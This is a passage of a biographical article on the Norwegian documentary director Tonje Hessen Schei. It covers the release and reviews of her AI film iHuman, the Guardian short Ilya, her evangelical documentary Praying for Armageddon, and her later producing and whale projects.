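Schei agrees with Sutskever that AI will be as smart as people or smarter. She told Business Doc Europe that this would happen "very soon", and that she didn't regard the people in her film as delusional. But in her interviews she talks mostly about the people in charge. She describes them as a very small group of young, extremely rich white men who have a narrow view of the world because they have spent most of their lives in front of screens. The race between the United States and China frightens her because ethics and human benefit are not the main priority.

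Schei does see benefits in AI. While making the film she met people from Amnesty and UNICEF who had grants to use it in their work, and she hopes it will help to cure diseases such as cancer. But she thinks the problems far outweigh the benefits for now, because most of the money in AI goes into "spying, brainwashing and killing". A speaker in the film uses a similar phrase, but to describe what AI is mostly developed for, not where the money goes, and by "brainwashing" the speaker means advertising. Neither Schei nor the speaker gives figures, and advertising makes up much of the total, whatever it is.

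In the abstract of a talk she gave in Trondheim in March 2020, included in Meta.Morf's *Our New World Order* (2020), Hessen Schei calls for regulation, legislation and ethical standards, and warns that without them people risk losing control of the technology and of democracy. In the Business Doc Europe interview she goes further and says that society shouldn't build AI into its structures until it has solved the main problems. Her examples are harms that were already happening, namely bias in hiring, insurance and predictive policing.

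Taken literally, her proposal would delay a cancer scanner as well as a police algorithm. It would be easier to defend if it covered only decisions about people's jobs, money or freedom. It also restricts only the use of AI, so a laboratory could keep building the AGI that she expects soon, and the danger Sutskever describes begins during development. The proposal addresses her worry about present abuses of power much better than it addresses the risk of losing control of AI.

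### Release and impact campaign

*iHuman* premiered at IDFA in Amsterdam on 23 November 2019. *Variety*, as quoted by Cinephil, reported that more than 700 people came to a screening at ten on a Sunday morning. After the screening on 24 November, Edward Snowden, who had leaked documents on American mass surveillance in 2013, joined Schei by Skype from Moscow. Fang, Poulson and Wizner also took part.

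Snowden said he found it hard to watch data scientists in the film speak "almost with a sense of glee" about how much data people produce. He told the audience that their phones were reporting their location and contacts all day, along with those of people nearby who had never agreed to it. Wizner worried more about people becoming as stupid as computers than about computers becoming as smart as people. According to Business Doc Europe's *From Moscow to Amsterdam for AI* (2019), he expected job applicants and students to start writing whatever would score well with the software that reads their CVs and marks their exams. Schei said the "extreme power" of the big technology companies had surprised her most.

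The next day she spoke at the UN Forum on Business and Human Rights in Geneva. Before the premiere, she had joined panels on AI at the Berlin and Cannes film festivals. These events were part of an impact campaign, a series of screenings and debates meant to influence policy or opinion. Think-Film Impact Production, one of the film's co-producers, specialises in such campaigns.

The pandemic moved much of the festival run online. Hot Docs in Toronto recorded a discussion with Schei, Fang and Hao Li, a deepfake researcher who says in the film that government and military intelligence agencies fund a lot of his work. Bloor St. Culture Corridor's *iHuman VOD // Hot Docs at Home* (2021) shows that viewers could still rent the film with that discussion the following spring. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, held an online debate for policymakers. Its page on *iHuman* lists Schei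 alongside Paul Nemitz of the European Commission, Julie Brill of Microsoft and Jack Clark, who has worked on policy at OpenAI and Anthropic. NDLA's *iHuman*, part of a national collection of teaching materials, gave Norwegian schools the film with discussion questions. The campaign reached people who write and negotiate rules, but nobody has tied a particular law or policy to it.

*iHuman* won Best Norwegian Documentary at the 2020 HUMAN festival in Oslo, according to Cinephil, but Ro*co Films credits it with an audience award from the same festival. Publicity for documentaries often mentions Oscar eligibility, which is not a nomination. The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences' *Animated, Documentary and International Feature Films Eligible for 93rd Oscars Announced* lists 238 eligible documentaries for that year's awards. Fifteen were shortlisted, and *iHuman* was not among them.

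### Reviews

Most critics thought the subject important and the film good-looking. Taylor (2020), in *iHuman (2019)*, gave it four stars and praised Schei's access to leading figures. The most common complaint was that the film tried to cover too much. Ferrell (2020), in *iHUMAN*, thought this made some parts superficial, but he still gave it 3.5 out of 5 and would happily have watched more than two hours of it.

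Several reviewers found much of the film familiar. Carsten Knox, in Halifax Bloggers' *#LDF2020 Review — iHuman* (2020), already knew roughly half of the material and wanted more real examples and less "dour doomsaying". His criticism is fair for the scenes about AGI, but less so for those about Maven, Dragonfly and Xinjiang, which include many specific details. Take One Cinema also found little new in the film, but thought it tied the material together well.

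A line about people dismissing bad news also annoyed Knox, who took it as the filmmakers' way of protecting themselves from criticism. But the speaker in the film is Kosinski, who is describing the reaction to his own research and soon afterward mentions the death threats he received.

One Room With View's *iHuman review* (2020) mainly criticized the film's alarming tone. Its critic compared the film to horror and found it "informative but unhelpful" because it has no call to action. The closing appeal for international governance partly answers that criticism, but it gives ordinary viewers nothing to do themselves. Schei hadn't tried to reassure anyone. When Business Doc Europe asked what comfort people could take from the film, she replied that there was relatively little.

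In *iHuman Review*, Kempler concluded that a country which stops chasing the latest technology is doomed to fall behind, and that America was losing to China. The film left him wanting America to move faster, which Schei can hardly have intended, since she had called the technology race extremely scary.

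## Later films and producing, 2020 to 2026

In 2020, while *iHuman* was showing at online festivals, Schei received the Chicken & Egg Award. The award, from an American organisation that supports women who make documentaries, gave experienced directors a $50,000 grant and a year of mentoring. Unlike most documentary grants, it goes to a person rather than a named project, which helps a director whose films take five to eight years each. According to Chicken & Egg Films, its support for her next feature, *Praying For Armageddon*, came through the award.

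### Companies and producing

Schei co-founded UpNorth Film in 2017, according to a Screen Daily report on IMDb. Besides *iHuman*, the company's films include *Golden Dawn Girls* and *Recruiting for Jihad*, both about extremists. She also began producing films for other directors, including Dalia Al-Kury's *Privacy of Wounds* (2018). In that film, three former political prisoners from Syria shut themselves in a replica cell and talk about what happened to them.

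In March 2022 she moved to Oslo Pictures, the company behind Joachim Trier's feature *The Worst Person in the World*. She joined the director Tommy Gulliksen there, together with Bjarte Mørner Tveit, the producer of *The Mole*, an undercover film about North Korea. Business Doc Europe's *Top Norwegian doccers join forces at Oslo Pictures* (2022) describes a plan to make documentaries for the world market, starting with Gulliksen's *Sound of Ice* and five other projects.

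By 2025 the three were working together at another company, Dox Division. *Sound of Ice*, about a musician who plays instruments carved from ice, had moved there, with Mørner Tveit and Peter Engel as producers. Gulliksen had also moved there. Anne Marte Blindheim produced Gulliksen's *Facing War* (2025), and Schei was its executive producer, a credit for someone who backs or advises a film without directing it or running its daily production.

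*Facing War* follows Jens Stoltenberg, a former Norwegian prime minister, through his last year as secretary general of NATO, as he tries to keep its members united behind Ukraine. According to its publicity, Gulliksen was the first filmmaker to film inside NATO's war room. The film opened CPH:DOX, the Copenhagen documentary festival, with a gala pictured in Documentary Magazine's *CPH:DOX 2025* (2025). Stoltenberg's cooperation gave Gulliksen access that Schei never had for *Drone*, but it also meant that NATO could ask him to leave the room. It is unclear how much Schei shaped the film, so it is weak evidence of her views on NATO.

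### Ilya

The Guardian's *Ilya* (2023) is a short film made up of interviews Schei did with Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI for *iHuman*. The newspaper put it on YouTube on 2 November 2023, the second day of the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, and it had about 650,000 views by May 2024.

Schei had filmed the footage between 2016 and 2019, at least three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Guardian wrote, in a description that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted, that Sutskever was developing "the chat language model" during those years. This is imprecise, since OpenAI's first GPT model dates from 2018 and could only continue a text. Sutskever was better known by 2023, as one of the scientists behind ChatGPT, than in 2020, when The Guardian's review of *iHuman* introduced him as Elon Musk's computer scientist.

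In the film, Sutskever defines AGI as a system that outdoes people at every job and task. This is stricter than the usual definition, since a system that only matched a good accountant or engineer wouldn't count. He expects AI to solve problems such as disease and poverty, but also to make fake news and cyberattacks much worse and perhaps to let dictatorships last indefinitely. He also asks whether a race to build AGI will be good or bad for humanity. Unlike in *iHuman*, he is the only speaker, and nobody questions his forecasts.

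Fifteen days after the film came out, OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. Sutskever, a board member, had supported the dismissal but then said he regretted it, and Altman was back within a week. Many people then wanted to know what Sutskever believed, and they could watch Schei's interviews with him. He left OpenAI in May 2024, co-founded Safe Superintelligence the next month and became its chief executive in July 2025.

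### Praying for Armageddon

Schei had released her fifth feature, *Praying for Armageddon*, earlier in 2023. The 97-minute documentary is about American evangelicals who look forward to the end of the world and their influence on US policy towards Israel. It took eight years to make, so she was also making *iHuman* for much of that time. Michael Rowley co-directed the film and did most of the camerawork. He had grown up among evangelicals in Texas, which helped the crew win the trust of people who might have turned away a Norwegian director.

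Norwegian public money covered more than half of the film's budget of about $1.2 million. UpNorth Film produced it with companies in Germany, Finland and Sweden, although Schei had left for Oslo Pictures a year before the premiere.

The film's argument begins with the theology of the believers it shows, who read the Book of Revelation as a forecast that Jesus will return on horseback, sword in hand, and win a final battle in the Holy Land. Senses of Cinema (2023) connects this theology to foreign policy by explaining that Christian Zionists believe Jews must control the Holy Land before Jesus can return, and that Jews who do not then convert will go to hell. Screen Daily's *America’s extreme religious right is shaping the political landscape at home* describes Israel as "a means to a cataclysmic end" for these Christians.

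Schei and Rowley then trace how this belief reaches the government. The film puts evangelicals at about 30% of American voters. Republican politicians depend on them and give their leaders access in return. Pastor John Hagee founded Christians United for Israel (CUFI), which claims ten million members and lobbies for military aid. Ralph Drollinger, a basketball player turned clergyman, led weekly Bible studies for members of Donald Trump's cabinet and offered "Biblical clarity" on political questions. The film's main example of evangelical influence is Trump's decision to move the US embassy from Tel Aviv to Jerusalem.

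Private money is also involved. Cineuropa's *Praying for Armageddon* (2023) singles out the City of David, officially an archaeological project in East Jerusalem, which the reviewer regards as a way of extending settlers' hold on Palestinian land. Screen Anarchy's *Jihlava 2023 Review* (2023) wrongly attributes the military aid to American donors. The aid comes from the US government, and CUFI lobbies for it.

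### Bikers, pastors and a reporter

Lee Fang, the investigative reporter who had explained Project Maven in *iHuman*, connects these strands as he travels around the United States trying to question the movement's leaders. Hagee declined an interview, so he appears mainly on stage, telling crowds about the end times. Robert Jeffress, a Texas pastor and Fox News contributor close to Trump, speaks to Fang and assures him with a smile that there is "nothing to fear" from the apocalypse. POV Magazine's *Praying for Armageddon* (2023) found Fang's conversation with Frank Schaeffer the most revealing. Schaeffer, a former preacher from a famous evangelical family, now warns against a religious movement with so many guns.

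The film's most memorable character, Gary Burd, has far less power. He is a pastor in Texas who runs Mission: M25, a ministry for bikers, and the crew began filming him in 2016. Dazed's *How the prophecy of Armageddon became a political force in the US* opens with a scene in which he lays out his collection of huge silver weapons on a table and predicts "a blood bath like we've never witnessed since the Civil War". He leads his followers on a prayer ride to Lebanon, Kansas, near the geographical centre of the country. At a crowded gathering there, small children go up on stage, apparently ready to fight in the war their parents are praying for, and Cineuropa's critic thought the children were brainwashed.

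Schei and Rowley also went to Israel and the Palestinian territories, which American policy affects. There they filmed the Palestinian journalist Mohammed El-Kurd, the Israeli rabbi Arik Ascherman and a guide from Grassroots Al-Quds, a Palestinian organisation that shows visitors what settlers have taken over.

Late in the film, the filmmakers turn to the US military. Film Freak Central describes ministries that preach to new soldiers and baptise them at the end of basic training. Screen Daily's reviewer worried that people who welcome the end of the world might control America's nuclear weapons. Baptising recruits is little evidence of that, since they don't decide whether to launch a missile. But pressure on young soldiers to join a religion is a serious complaint in itself.

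### How fair is its picture of evangelicals?

Corrado (2023), in *#HotDocs23 Review*, gave the film two and a half stars out of four and made the best case against it. He thought most Christians would find Burd extreme, and that the film did not show that his beliefs were more than fringe or that they drive policy.

He is right about Burd, who is in the film because he is good to watch. Screen Daily, which liked the film much more, suspected that the bikers were mainly a danger to themselves. But the belief that Israel has a part in God's plan isn't fringe. The Political Quarterly cites Pew Research Center findings that 69% of white evangelicals believe God gave Israel to the Jewish people, and that 59% see the country as the fulfilment of prophecy. It also gives estimates of about 33 million to 40 million Christian Zionists in the United States.

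These figures don't show how many people want to hasten the battle. A person can believe that Israel fulfils a prophecy and still hope for peace there, and many evangelicals hold that God alone decides when the world ends. CUFI often justifies its work with a different passage, God's promise in Genesis to bless those who bless Abraham. *About the film*, on the Praying for Armageddon website, is therefore unfair in describing "a movement that ultimately aims to destroy our civilization". Burd and Hagee talk about the coming war with obvious excitement, but the film can't show how many ordinary churchgoers share it.

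The evidence for evangelical influence on policy is mixed. Schei's case is good on the US embassy's move to Jerusalem. Hagee and Jeffress both prayed at the opening in May 2018, and Trump told a crowd in Wisconsin two years later that he had moved the embassy for the evangelicals. Congress had already voted for the move by large majorities in 1995, though successive presidents had put it off. Evangelical pressure probably explains why Trump acted when they had not, but the idea had support far beyond the churches.

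Military aid fits the argument less well. Barack Obama, whom most white evangelicals had voted against, approved the largest American aid agreement with Israel in 2016, worth $38 billion over ten years. Joe Biden, who also depended little on their votes, kept arming Israel after October 2023. American governments have had strategic reasons to support Israel, and many supporters of Israel have no interest in Armageddon. Corrado complains that the film connects all American support to one movement. That objection would not apply to the narrower claim that evangelicals make it politically difficult for Republicans to put pressure on Israel.

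### Release and reviews

*Praying for Armageddon* premiered at CPH:DOX on 20 March 2023 in the F:act Award, a competition for journalistic documentaries, as Screen Daily (2023) had announced. It had its North American premiere at Hot Docs in Toronto in May. DR Sales, the sales arm of the Danish broadcaster, sold the Canadian rights to LevelFilm, and several European broadcasters, including the BBC, bought the film. According to Journeyman Pictures, it won the prize for best film at the Festival des Libertés in Brussels and received two Amanda nominations, for best documentary and best editing.

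Schei considered Americans her most important audience. The film reached them at the Hamptons International Film Festival on 8 October 2023, the day after Hamas attacked Israel. The war in Gaza changed how people saw the film. Screen Anarchy, reviewing the Czech premiere that autumn, thought the fighting gave it more weight, because some evangelicals might see such a war as a step towards the rapture, when they expect to rise to heaven. Rowley made a similar argument in the Christian magazine *Sojourners* in November.

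At the same festival, Schei joined a panel on that year's strikes by Hollywood writers and actors. According to a Deadline report on IMDb, she and the other two filmmakers were fairly gloomy, partly because of the threat from AI.

Most critics found the subject alarming but disagreed about whether the film justified that alarm. Jessica Kiang's *Variety* review, reprinted by Daily Times as *Praying for Armageddon*, called the film "glossy, persuasive and increasingly alarming". Screen Anarchy praised its journalistic approach and found little conjecture. Kristian Ditlev Jensen of the Danish magazine *Ekko* gave it three stars out of six and thought it so partisan that it felt like propaganda.

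Parker (2023), in *Hot Docs 2023 Review*, thought Schei explained the link between prophecy and policy well, but made all her best points early and then repeated them until the doomsaying became numbing. POV Magazine's review recommended the film as an introduction but criticized it for not suggesting what an ordinary person could do. One critic had said much the same about *iHuman*.

### The Whale Mystery and Deep Code

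Schei's next film, *The Whale Mystery*, appears to be about whales. The Norwegian Film Institute gave it a grant in 2025. In the institute's *Production Grants Awarded to Benjamin Ree and Margreth Olin*, chief executive Kjersti Mo names Schei as the director and groups the film with two other large documentaries meant for an international audience, but does not describe it.

The Danish Carlsberg Foundation's *The Whale Mystery* (2024) records a grant of one million Danish kroner to Peter Engel of Wingman Media for a documentary of the same name. The film follows scientists and technologists who are using AI to decode how whales communicate, in order to find out why thousands of them die in mass strandings every year. The foundation doesn't name Schei, but Engel also produced *Sound of Ice* with her colleague Mørner Tveit, so this is almost certainly the film that the NFI supported.

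Software can sort thousands of hours of recordings into recurring sounds, but to learn what the sounds mean, the scientists have to match them with what the whales were doing at the time. To study strandings, they would also need recordings of a group shortly before it swam ashore, and nobody knows in advance which group that will be. Still, whales live in close social groups, and it is reasonable to ask whether healthy animals follow a sick or lost one because of something they hear. The project would also let Schei film a hopeful use of AI and return to the natural world that, in *Play Again*, she feared children were losing.

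She was due to show part of an upcoming documentary, *Deep Code*, at the Norwegian conference Fortellingens kraft ("the power of the story") in September 2026. *Deep Code* may well be a new name for *The Whale Mystery*, since the title would suit a film about decoding sounds from the sea, but no public source confirms this or gives a release date for either title. Engel is the only producer on record for *The Whale Mystery*, and no source names one for *Deep Code*.

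In the conference programme, she describes what drives her work with a saying usually attributed to Augustine, that hope has two daughters, anger at how things are and the courage to change them. She also says there that storytellers share the power to help change society. Her talk was to be about method, including how to keep up flow and stamina "in an era of AI and geopolitical upheaval".
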